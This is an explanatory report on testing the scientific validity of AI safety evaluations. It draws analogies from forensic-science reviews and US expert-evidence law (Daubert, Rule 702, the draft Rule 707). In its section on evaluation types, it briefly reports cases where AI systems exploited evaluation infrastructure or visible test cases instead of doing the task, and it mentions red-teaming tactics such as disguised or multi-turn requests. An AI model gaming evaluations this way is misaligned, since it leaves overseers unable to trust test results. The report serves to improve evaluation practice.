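# Screening evaluation methods for scientific validity before AI safety decisions rely on them

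## What it means to screen an evaluation method

An evaluation method is a procedure that turns observations of a system or a case into a finding. Examples include a set of test questions for an AI model, a fingerprint comparison and a psychological test. Screening a method means deciding, before its results are used in a decision, whether anyone may rely on it for a stated purpose. Courts have screened the methods of expert witnesses for about a century, and regulators of medicines and nuclear plants have their own procedures. The AI safety field has come to the problem late, although developers, and recently legislators, already rely a good deal on test results.

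Suppose a developer has trained a language model and wants to know whether to release it. Its safety team gives the model 520 harmful requests, including requests for help with phishing, poisons and identity theft. The model refuses all 520, and the developer concludes that it is safe to release. We will use this fictional but ordinary case to illustrate each step of screening. We can accept that the model refused every request, but we need to examine whether those refusals show that it is safe to release.

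### Method, application and evaluator

People who challenge a result like this one often treat three questions as one: whether the method can work at all, whether the team carried it out properly, and whether the evaluators are competent. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) named the first two in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report on techniques such as fingerprint, bitemark and DNA comparison. Foundational validity is evidence that a method can give correct answers at a known rate under stated conditions. Validity as applied is evidence that someone carried the method out properly in the case at hand.

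A method is foundationally valid only for particular uses. PCAST found DNA analysis foundationally valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two people, but not for complex mixtures that an examiner interprets by judgement, although the laboratory processing is nearly the same.

In the running example, the method can fail even if a skilled team runs the 520 requests exactly as the protocol prescribes and scores every answer correctly. If all 520 are blunt one-line questions, the test leaves out people who disguise a request as fiction or spread it over a long conversation. The list may also be too easy. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests for language models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass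 rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, with almost every model passing almost every item. A perfect score on such a list hardly separates one current model from another, though it might still separate weaker ones.

Suppose the list works and the team is experienced. During the run, the connection to the model drops for an hour, and the scoring script counts the empty replies as refusals. Or the team tests a version with a content filter that the released product will lack. Either error produces a result that supports no conclusion, even though the method is sound and the team is capable. Forensic laboratories have the same problem. Two people are very unlikely to share a full DNA profile, but laboratories sometimes mix up or contaminate samples, and PCAST estimated that such human and technical failures may cause hundreds of times more false matches than coincidence does.

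Incompetence in the evaluator can be harder to notice, because a largely automatic test may give correct results no matter who runs it. Suppose the developer hires a contractor who follows the instructions and runs a sound test without error, but has no idea what share of dangerous models the list would miss or whether the result still holds once the model can browse the web. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, give a real case of this kind, *State v. Garrison*, a murder prosecution in Arizona. A dentist testified that the probability of two sets of teeth being identical was about eight in one million, but he didn't know the formula behind the figure, only that it was "computerized". Kaye and Stern accept that a practitioner may operate a proven routine without understanding it in depth, but the training needed to operate it may not qualify the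 same person to explain the research behind it. On this view, the developer could accept the contractor's 520 scores but should give no weight to the contractor's opinion of what they mean.

Sources differ on whether an evaluator's competence is part of validity. PCAST treats the examiner's capability as part of validity as applied, while US federal courts consider it separately. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual for federal judges, a judge who faces an objection must find that the witness is qualified, that the opinion comes from reliable methods, and that it reflects a reliable application of them. Separate treatment suits AI evaluation better, because competence is the easiest of the three to display and so the most likely to be accepted as evidence of the other two. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026),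 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method can support the claim.

These questions also require different evidence. To learn whether a method can work, researchers run a validation study, which tests the method on cases whose true answers they already know. To learn whether a team applied it properly, a reviewer needs the procedures, raw results and notes. Proficiency tests measure an evaluator's competence on problems with known answers. A team can repeat a botched run, and a better evaluator can reinterpret the results of a good one, but neither will help if the method cannot support the conclusion.

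### What a score stands for

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks measure abstract properties indirectly, and that those properties have no definite metric. In measurement research, a construct is the property a method is meant to measure, such as honesty or the ability to assist an attack. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

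In the running example, the developer never names the construct. The word "safe" suggests something broad, perhaps that releasing the model will not lead to serious harm. The list at best measures a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the team records only the number of refusals to 520 particular sentences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this structure a "proxy of a proxy". Designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number, and they need to justify each step separately.

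Stewart and colleagues tested the narrower reading, that the count measures one general tendency to refuse. They analysed how 81 AI models did on 398 items from HarmBench, the only one of four HELM Safety datasets on which models still differed. If a single tendency lay behind the scores, a statistical model with one dimension (one scale on which AI models differ) should predict passes and failures about as well as a model with several. They held back a fifth of the responses and compared predictions by log-loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, where lower is better. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322. A three-dimensional model, which separated direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, scored 0.258.

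So a HarmBench score appears to blend several tendencies, and two models with equal totals may differ on the one that matters for a given decision. This finding comes from a single pool of models, which is small for so many items, and claims about particular behaviours in HarmBench can still hold. But the developer with the 520 refusals now needs to show that their list measures one tendency, since it may well be a similar blend. Another way to test a construct is to compare whole benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 of them, reasoning that two benchmarks for the same concept should agree more closely than two for different concepts.

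### Consistency, error rates and the word "reliable"

Consistency is how closely results agree when the same person or another rater measures the same thing again. If the team repeats the 520 requests next week and counts 520 refusals again, the test has shown some consistency. Bitemark comparison is badly inconsistent. PCAST reported that examiners could not consistently agree even on whether an injury was a human bitemark. Consistency alone doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a bathroom scale can read five kilos too light every time.

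Measurement theorists use "reliable" to mean consistent, while lawyers use it to mean trustworthy. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in a footnote to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, its 1993 ruling on scientific evidence, which *DAUBERT FOOTNOTES* reproduces. The Court noted that scientists call a principle valid if it supports what it purports to show, and reliable if applying it produces consistent results. The Court itself used "evidentiary reliability" to mean trustworthiness. PCAST uses "reliability" to cover both consistency and accuracy. A statement that an AI benchmark is "highly reliable" may therefore be true in a statistics journal and badly misleading in a courtroom or a regulator's office. "Consistency" is the safer word for what measurement theorists mean.

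Accuracy is measured by two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the method flags anyway, and the false negative rate is the share of cases with the property that it misses. What counts as a positive depends on what the test looks for. If the 520 requests are meant to detect dangerous models, a positive result flags a model as dangerous. A model that would give real help to an attacker but refuses every request on the list is then a false negative, and a harmless model that fails because the scoring script misreads a polite refusal is a false positive. In criminal trials, PCAST worries most about false positives, since these can lead to the conviction of innocent people. A developer deciding on release has more reason to worry about false negatives, and a record of 520 refusals doesn't measure how often they occur.

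Even if a test's error rates stay the same, the meaning of a pass depends on the base rate, which is how common the property is among the cases that evaluators test. Suppose the list catches half of all dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, 95 pass, and 5 of those are dangerous, or one in 19. If 50 of the 100 are dangerous, 75 pass, and 25 of those are dangerous, or one in three.

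### The evaluations and what depends on them

The list of 520 requests is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and much of the procedure requires little judgement, though the scoring sometimes does. In HELM Safety, for instance, two other language models grade each answer on a five-point scale.

In a red-team exercise, people or programs act as attackers, trying to get the model to do what it should refuse and changing their approach as they go. The result depends heavily on how hard they try. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that success in breaking a model's safeguards varies with the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge of success and the defences in place, and that organisations set these differently. A report that a red team found nothing is hard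 to interpret without those details.

Evaluators can also give an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, a job in a simulated environment such as a mock company network, and watch what it does. This is closer to real use, but the simulation introduces its own problems. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, on systems that exploited the evaluation's infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the task. They treat these cases as examples, not as a measure of how common the behaviour is.

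Finally, some evaluations rely on expert judgement. A biologist, for example, might read a model's answers and judge whether they would help someone make a weapon. PCAST distinguishes between objective and subjective methods. An objective method specifies each step closely enough that people exercise little or no judgement. In a subjective method, key steps depend on an examiner's judgement, and only the examiner's record on cases with known answers can show whether their conclusions are right. Expert judgement is subjective, and so is most red-teaming by people.

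None of these kinds covers everything that safety decisions require. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union's taxonomy of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how dependably they perform. The analysis found no public benchmark questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

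Developers use such results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access. Increasingly, the results also bear on legal compliance. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent. California's SB 813, of September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations to check whether AI systems meet stated requirements, though developers don't have to use one. Applicants for designation need expertise, independence and documented methods. The conditions in both laws mostly concern the evaluator, and a method can be thoroughly documented even if no one has shown that it works.

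### Four ways of screening

Other institutions have dealt with doubtful methods for longer than AI developers have, and they screen them in four main ways. One is for a judge to decide whether a jury may hear evidence based on an expert's method. US federal judges use the Daubert factors, a short list of questions about matters such as testing and error rates. The party offering the evidence must show that the method is more likely than not reliable, but only if the other side objects. Another way is peer review, in which other researchers read a study before a journal publishes it, usually without a particular decision in mind.

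Required validation is the earliest form of screening. Whoever wants to use a method must first produce data showing that it suits the purpose, as regulators demand for some tests of medicines and some computer models of nuclear reactors. Withdrawal comes last, when new evidence shows that a method already in use gives wrong answers too often. By then, people may have relied on it for years.

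## How courts decide whether an expert's method may be heard

To decide whether a jury may hear an expert, US federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and three Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s that interpret it. Those decisions replaced a simpler test from 1923, which several states still use.

### Frye and general acceptance

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear the result of an early lie detector test, which inferred deception from changes in systolic blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed. It held that the principle behind an expert's testimony must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that the blood pressure test had not. The opinion was short and cited no authorities, but most American courts followed it for the next 70 years.

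Under *Frye*, as the National Academies describe it, a judge could essentially count how many people in the relevant scientific community accepted a method. The judge didn't have to understand the science, which is an advantage. But the result depends heavily on whom the judge counts, since people who make their living from a technique usually accept it. A sound new method also has to wait until its field accepts it.

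### Daubert

When the Federal Rules took effect in 1975, Rule 702 allowed a qualified witness to testify if specialised knowledge would assist the jury. It did not mention general acceptance, and courts disagreed about whether the *Frye* test had survived. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993).

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious birth defects. Their families blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer asked the court to decide the case without a trial and submitted a statement from an epidemiologist, Steven Lamm. He had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families answered with eight experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, comparisons of the drug's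 chemical structure with those of known toxins, and a reanalysis of the published human data.

The trial judge ruled for the manufacturer. He held that, with so much human data available, an opinion not based on such data was not generally accepted as a way to prove causation, and that nobody had published or peer reviewed the reanalysis. The first appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court sent the case back because nothing in Rule 702 requires general acceptance. It held that the trial judge must still make sure that an expert's testimony rests on a reliable foundation and is relevant to the question in the case. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

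The families won that argument but lost the case, because the appeal court excluded their experts again under the new standard. The experts had done their research on whether Bendectin causes birth defects solely for the lawsuit, no one had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained their methods. The court complained that it had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

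### What a judge asks under each factor

The Supreme Court meant the five Daubert factors as a flexible guide, so a method can do badly on one and still pass. Suppose a fraud victim sues the developer from the running example, claiming that its model helped the fraudster. The developer offers an expert who will testify, based on the 520 refusals, that the model does not give criminals useful help.

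The judge first considers whether the method can be tested and whether anyone has tested it. The Court thought this would ordinarily be a key question, since scientists form hypotheses and then try to show that they are false. The developer's method can be tested, because a team could take models known to help with fraud and see whether the 520 requests expose them. If nobody has tried this, it counts heavily against letting the expert testify about the method.

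Peer review and publication matter because other scientists may spot errors that the inventors of a method missed. The Court did not require publication, since good new work may not have been published yet. A developer may also have a decent reason to keep its test questions private, as models could otherwise learn the answers in training. The judge would then want to know whether any outsider had seen enough of the test to criticise it.

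The third factor is the known or potential rate of error. *Daubert* sets no maximum, so a judge has to decide what rate is tolerable for the purpose. The expert in the fraud case would need the test's false negative rate, which cannot be calculated from the 520 refusals.

Courts also consider whether standards control how people carry out the method, and whether anyone maintains those standards. The developer might do well on this factor, which is probably the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. A written protocol could fix the wording of the requests, the model's settings and the treatment of empty replies, so that two teams would run the test in the same way.

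General acceptance remains the last factor. Wide use by scientists who had alternatives counts in a method's favour, and a judge may reasonably be suspicious of a well-known method that few scientists support. For the developer, the useful question is whether other researchers accept counts of refusals as evidence about real misuse, not just whether they run such tests.

Later courts added more questions. A 2022 ruling in a data-breach case against the hotel company Marriott, cited by the National Academies, lists several of them. Judges ask whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations, whether they were as careful as they would be in their ordinary work, and whether their field is known to reach reliable results on this kind of question.

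### Joiner and Kumho Tire

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned a man with lung cancer who blamed his exposure to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. The trial judge excluded his experts. The appeal court reversed that ruling, reasoning that the Federal Rules favour admitting evidence and that a decision to exclude therefore deserved especially strict review. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that appeal judges must defer to the trial judge whether the ruling admits or excludes the expert, and may overturn it only for an abuse of discretion. As a result, two trial judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar evidence and an appeal court can uphold both.

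The Court then explained why the trial judge had been entitled to exclude these experts. The experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, his exposure had been far smaller, and the mice had developed a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited a study of workers at an Italian plant, but the researchers had not been willing to say that PCBs caused the workers' cancers. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to look only at methods, not conclusions, and *Joiner* made the two much harder to separate. The developer's expert has the same difficulty, because the expert draws a conclusion about everything a criminal might try from data on 520 written requests.

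*Daubert* dealt only with scientific testimony, so it was unclear whether the ruling covered engineers, appraisers and other practitioners. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) arose from a minivan accident in which an old, partly bald and badly repaired tyre blew out and a passenger died. The family's expert examined the tyre by sight and touch. He concluded that a tyre was defective unless he found at least two of four signs that it had been driven on while overloaded or underinflated. The Supreme Court held that the judge's duty to check reliability covers every kind of expert. The judge may decide which of the *Daubert* factors suit the field, but experts who rely on experience must be as rigorous in court as in their profession. The trial judge could exclude this expert because nothing showed that others in the industry used his two-out-of-four rule.

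This extension matters for AI evaluation because many findings there come from experienced people rather than formal experiments. A red-teamer who says "I have attacked dozens of models, and this one is hard to break" would have to explain how that experience supports the conclusion.

### Rule 702 since 2023

An amendment in 2000 wrote the substance of these decisions into Rule 702. The witness must be qualified, and the testimony must then meet four requirements:

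1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion follows from applying those methods soundly to the case at hand.

The party offering the expert, called the proponent, only has to show that each challenged requirement is more likely than not to be met. The judge does not have to find the opinion correct, and may admit two experts who contradict each other if both used reliable methods.

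Even so, many courts failed to apply the rule, partly because of a passage in *Daubert* itself. The Court called cross-examination and contrary evidence the appropriate means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence", meaning evidence that had already passed the judge's check. According to the National Academies, some readers took this to mean that judges should admit shaky opinions and let the jury decide how much to trust them. They treated admissibility as a question of weight. For example, a judge who makes this mistake admits an opinion based on too little data and tells the other side to raise the problem in cross-examination, when the rule requires the judge to exclude the opinion.

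The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, names this confusion as a reason for the 2023 amendment. The amended text explicitly states the "more likely than not" standard and puts the burden on the proponent. It also applies the fourth requirement to the opinion itself, so a judge should stop an expert from claiming more than the method can support. The developer's expert might be allowed to say that the model refused 520 requests of certain kinds, but not that the model is safe.

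### DNA software in the Sixth Circuit

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how the factors apply to software. Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. He had a previous conviction and could not legally possess a gun. The pistol carried DNA from three people, and prosecutors believed Gissantaner was the one who had contributed only about 7% of it.

Human examiners struggle with mixtures like this. The state police laboratory used STRmix, a program that models many possible combinations of DNA profiles and calculates how well each explains the sample. It reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. The program calculated that the DNA result was 49 million times more probable if Gissantaner was a contributor than if he was not. The trial judge heard from several experts, including two she had appointed,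 and excluded the result. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed her decision.

The appeal judges readily found that STRmix could be tested, since a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the software identifies them. On peer review, they counted more than 50 published articles. The program's developers had written many of these, but the judges did not think this disqualified the articles. For the error rate, they cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of some 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded them about 99% of the time, and most of its mistakes came with low likelihood ratios. Published guidelines governed the use of such software, and dozens of American laboratories, including the FBI's, had adopted STRmix. The appeal judges overturned the trial judge's ruling, despite the deference owed to her, because they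 thought she had misapplied the factors.

The error rate is the weakest part of this reasoning. A jury cannot learn from an average over many mixtures how the program performs when the suspect supplied 7% of the DNA. In 2016, PCAST found that the evidence supported such programs for three-person mixtures only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20%. Later studies extended the range, and the Sixth Circuit left the remaining criticisms for the jury to weigh. That is a defensible reading of a "more likely than not" standard, but under it courts can admit a method used near the limits of the conditions in which researchers have tested it.

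### AI output without an expert

In *Gissantaner*, experts could explain the software and answer questions about it. Rule 702 applies less clearly when a party offers a program's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit.

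In its May 2025 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a draft of a new Rule 707 for comment, and the draft was published that August. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee had voted eight to one for publication, but the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* notes the committee's warning that publication created no presumption in favour of the rule.

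Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed. The most common complaint concerned the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which urged the committee to reject the draft, pointed out that the phrase literally covers a computer printout. Some commentators thought the rule premature because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, arguing that such output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

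Another objection was that Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. According to testimony in a hearing packet published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), judges should not have to translate the rule's vocabulary "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". The committee saw a drawback in writing separate criteria, since courts would then apply one test to an AI output presented with an expert and another to the same output presented without one. Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought that unbiased validation studies could be enough.

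On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule but kept a revised draft for further study. The draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", as Congress defined it in a 2020 statute, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof.

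The note attached to the draft is more useful to AI evaluators than the rule itself. It suggests that judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it;
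- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why it works.

A judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although an expert may make up for the missing explanation with validation studies that show a low error rate. The questions of explainability and error rate would apply as much to the language models that grade answers in HELM Safety as to a facial recognition program.

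The committee heard from technology and legal experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose was to decide whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on faked evidence were necessary. The meeting did not settle the matter. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, the same problem that had made the first draft's wording fail. By 3 November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Even before the October meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had put any version of Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest.

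Bellin would instead fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Hearsay rules generally bar witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, and the existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. The committee doubts that hearsay law is suitable, since its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and no one can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal has the advantage of stopping the police officer in his example without a new definition of reliability, but a judge would still need some way to tell a well-validated program from a poor one.

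### England and Canada

England and Wales have no direct equivalent of Rule 702. In 2011, the Law Commission, an official law reform body, proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, and the courts instead adopted procedural rules and a practice direction that list reliability factors for judges to consider. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) describes a recommendation that experts in civil cases declare any AI use that generates or influences the substance of their reports, with enough information for others to scrutinise the method. Such a declaration would not require the AI tool to meet any standard.

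Canadian judges apply a test from *R. v. Mohan* (1994), under which expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, come from a qualified expert, and not fall under another exclusionary rule. They look more closely at novel science and weigh the benefits of hearing an expert against the risks. Ontario may soon add civil rules for AI-generated evidence. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, describes requirements for parties to disclose AI systems, training methods and prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that existing law could already handle such evidence, much as critics of Rule 707 had argued in the United States.

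### Where an admissibility rule stops

These rules apply only in litigation. A developer can release a model on the basis of 520 refusals without a judge's permission, and no judge will examine the test unless somebody sues or prosecutes and a party offers the result as evidence. By then, the model may have been in use for years.

The other side must also object, so a worthless method can reach the jury if the opposing lawyer does not realise it is worthless, cannot afford an expert or has no access to the software.

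A ruling also determines only whether the jury hears the expert's opinion. If the judge in the fraud case excludes the developer's expert, the developer can still use the same 520 requests to decide whether to release its next model.

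## Why discredited methods stay in use in courts and safety assessment

Judges still admit some methods decades after scientists found them unsound. In bite-mark comparison, the best-documented example, a dentist compares an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth and says whether the suspect could have caused it. Scientific reviewers have criticised the method repeatedly since 2009, yet in 2025 the Court of Appeal in England approved a cautious version of it.

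### Bite-mark comparison and its reviewers

American courts have relied on bite marks since *People v. Marx* (1975), a California case in which a murder victim had a bite on the nose. According to the forensic scientist Max Houck, few people then trusted bite marks to identify anyone, but this mark was very clear and the defendant's teeth were highly unusual. The defence objected that this kind of evidence was new. The court replied that the dentists had used established techniques, such as X-rays, models and photographs. Those techniques can record a set of teeth accurately, but they do not show that anyone can trace a mark on skin to one person.

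The judges in *Marx* recognised that bite marks often lack clear detail (Morgan, 2024, *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*). Skin moves and distorts under a bite, and the mark changes as a living victim heals or a body decays. Many forensic dentists opposed using bite marks in criminal trials for reasons like these. But later courts cited *Marx* to justify a much broader use of the method.

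Bite-mark comparison became famous in 1979, when four dentists linked the serial killer Ted Bundy to a bite mark on a victim. Each of the four went on to work on hundreds of cases and later contributed to a wrongful conviction. Morgan counts at least 27 wrongful convictions associated with errors in bite-mark comparison. Nobody knows how many cases have involved the method, so this count doesn't give an error rate.

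In 2006, Congress authorised the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science, and the Academy's committee reported in 2009. It found that, of all forensic methods, only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect a trace to a specific person with a high degree of certainty. For bite marks, it found no thorough study of large populations that established they were unique, and no scientific proof that skin can take and keep a unique pattern. The committee did think it reasonable to assume that comparing bite marks could sometimes reliably exclude a suspect.

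The National Academies committee also criticized the courts. Giannelli (2018), in *Forensic Science*, quotes its conclusion that they had been "utterly ineffective" in dealing with unvalidated methods. The report's chapter on courts, *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*, gives several reasons, including that appeals courts review rulings narrowly and that judges and lawyers lack scientific expertise.

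In 2016, PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting the standards for foundational validity. In a draft report of October 2022, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency, found that the data did not support three premises of the field. Skin does not consistently record the pattern of a person's front teeth accurately, and nobody has shown that the pattern is unique to each person or that analysts can read it accurately enough even to exclude a suspect. The last finding undermines the one use the 2009 committee had thought reasonable.

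NIST drew on experiments by Mary Bush of the State University of New York at Buffalo, who studied bite marks on human cadavers and found significant, unpredictable distortion. Real cases are probably harder to analyze because living victims, unlike cadavers, bruise.

The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, gradually restricted the conclusions examiners may report, revising its standards in 2013, 2016 and 2018. Examiners who follow them may now report only that a person is excluded, that the person is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

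### Bite marks in court since the reviews

In 2016, after the wrongful conviction of Steven Chaney, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite-mark comparison, and Texas courts have deferred to it. Morgan wrote in June 2024 that no other US jurisdiction barred the evidence. No published decision since then appears to have excluded bite-mark evidence from a trial, but many trial rulings are never published.

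Courts have been more willing to act on old convictions. Jimmie Duncan spent 27 years on death row in Louisiana for the murder of his girlfriend's toddler. At his 1998 trial, prosecutors relied on a dentist, Michael West, who claimed to match marks on the girl's body to Duncan's teeth. According to ProPublica's *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*, a video that jurors never saw shows West grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the body, seemingly making marks where none had been. In June 2026, the state's supreme court unanimously upheld a decision overturning his conviction. The next month, a man in Oregon was released after 37 years. KLCC's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (2026) reports that he was the first person to have a conviction overturned under a new state law on discredited forensics, although he still faces the original charges.

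An American court came closest to ruling against bite-mark comparison itself in September 2026. Charles McCrory had been in prison in Alabama since 1985 for killing his wife. Richard Souviron, a dentist who had testified against Bundy, told the jury that two small marks on her arm matched McCrory's teeth. He later withdrew that testimony. *A Judge Called the Bite-Mark Evidence 'Rank Speculation.'* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that a federal judge, R. Austin Huffaker, found the trial fundamentally unfair and noted that neither side seriously disputed that such testimony would be inadmissible today. But he was ruling on an old conviction and on a claim to have identified the biter. His ruling does not settle whether a judge should admit a dentist's weaker claim that a suspect is "not excluded".

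The English court had to rule on that kind of testimony. Alfie Phillips, aged 18 months, died after a sustained assault in a caravan where only his mother, Sian Hedges, and her partner were with him. A forensic dentist, Philip Marsden, concluded that a mark on the boy's back was probably a bite. He said the partner's teeth could not have made it but the mother's could. Her lawyers called another dental expert, Iain Pretty, who argued that the science was too weak for any court to admit such comparisons. The trial judge let Marsden testify. *Rex v Hedges* (Sharp, 2025) gives the Court of Appeal's reasons for refusing to hear an appeal.

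There is a reasonable case for this decision. Marsden did not claim that teeth are unique or that he could name the biter, and there were only two candidates. According to a summary by the Expert Witness Institute, the court accepted that nobody can identify a person from a bite mark alone, but held that a qualified dentist could say whether a suspect shared an unusual feature visible in a clear mark. The court also thought the other evidence against Hedges was very strong.

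The court's treatment of the research is less convincing. Pretty had relied on a study in which 23 forensic dentists and students judged the same photographs twice, eight weeks apart. They disagreed about which marks were bites, and some changed their minds. The court discounted this because the disagreement was smaller among the experienced participants, but only three of the 23 described themselves as very experienced. Even perfect agreement among those three would show only that their judgments were consistent, which doesn't make them accurate. NIST's objection also covered exclusions as well as identifications.

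### Studies of judges after *Daubert*

*Daubert* was meant to make judges look at the science. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). About nine in ten supported this gatekeeping role, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance fairly well. Only about one in 20 showed a clear understanding of error rates or of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Judges in real cases have written arguments and experts to help them, so the survey may understate what they can do, though this help is most useful when somebody has objected to the evidence.

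Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested the effect of the rule in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005). They reasoned that if *Daubert* were stricter than *Frye*, companies facing injury lawsuits in *Frye* states would have more reason to move their cases to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. They compared how often defendants did this in Connecticut, which had adopted *Daubert*, and New York, which had kept *Frye*, then made a similar comparison nationally. The state's choice of rule made no significant difference to how often defendants moved cases. This evidence is indirect, since lawyers move cases for many reasons and may misjudge how strict a court will be.

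A study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill (2001) for the research organisation RAND gives more support to the view that *Daubert* worked. It covered 399 opinions by federal trial judges in civil cases between 1980 and 1999. After *Daubert*, judges looked at the reliability of expert evidence more closely and excluded a larger share of the challenged evidence. The exclusion rate fell again from about 1997, perhaps because lawyers had stopped offering their weakest experts. Written opinions are a selective sample, and judges may have excluded some sound evidence, but the change is what one would expect if they had taken the ruling seriously.

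*Reality Bites* (Beecher-Monas, 2009) also describes civil judges as active gatekeepers who routinely held hearings on scientific validity, even in states that used *Frye*. In litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, for example, a judge refused to let a cardiologist testify that the drug was connected to a man's heart attack. This fits Cheng and Yoon's result, because *Daubert* may have alerted judges to bad science whichever rule their state applied.

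Criminal courts changed much less. Giannelli cites a study of reported criminal cases by Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002), who found that *Daubert* had no effect on how often courts admitted expert testimony. Michael Risinger (2000) found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost theirs. The rule was the same in both kinds of case, with a few exceptions, such as Georgia, where a statute then set a stricter standard for civil cases. The wording of the rule therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

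### Precedent and appeals

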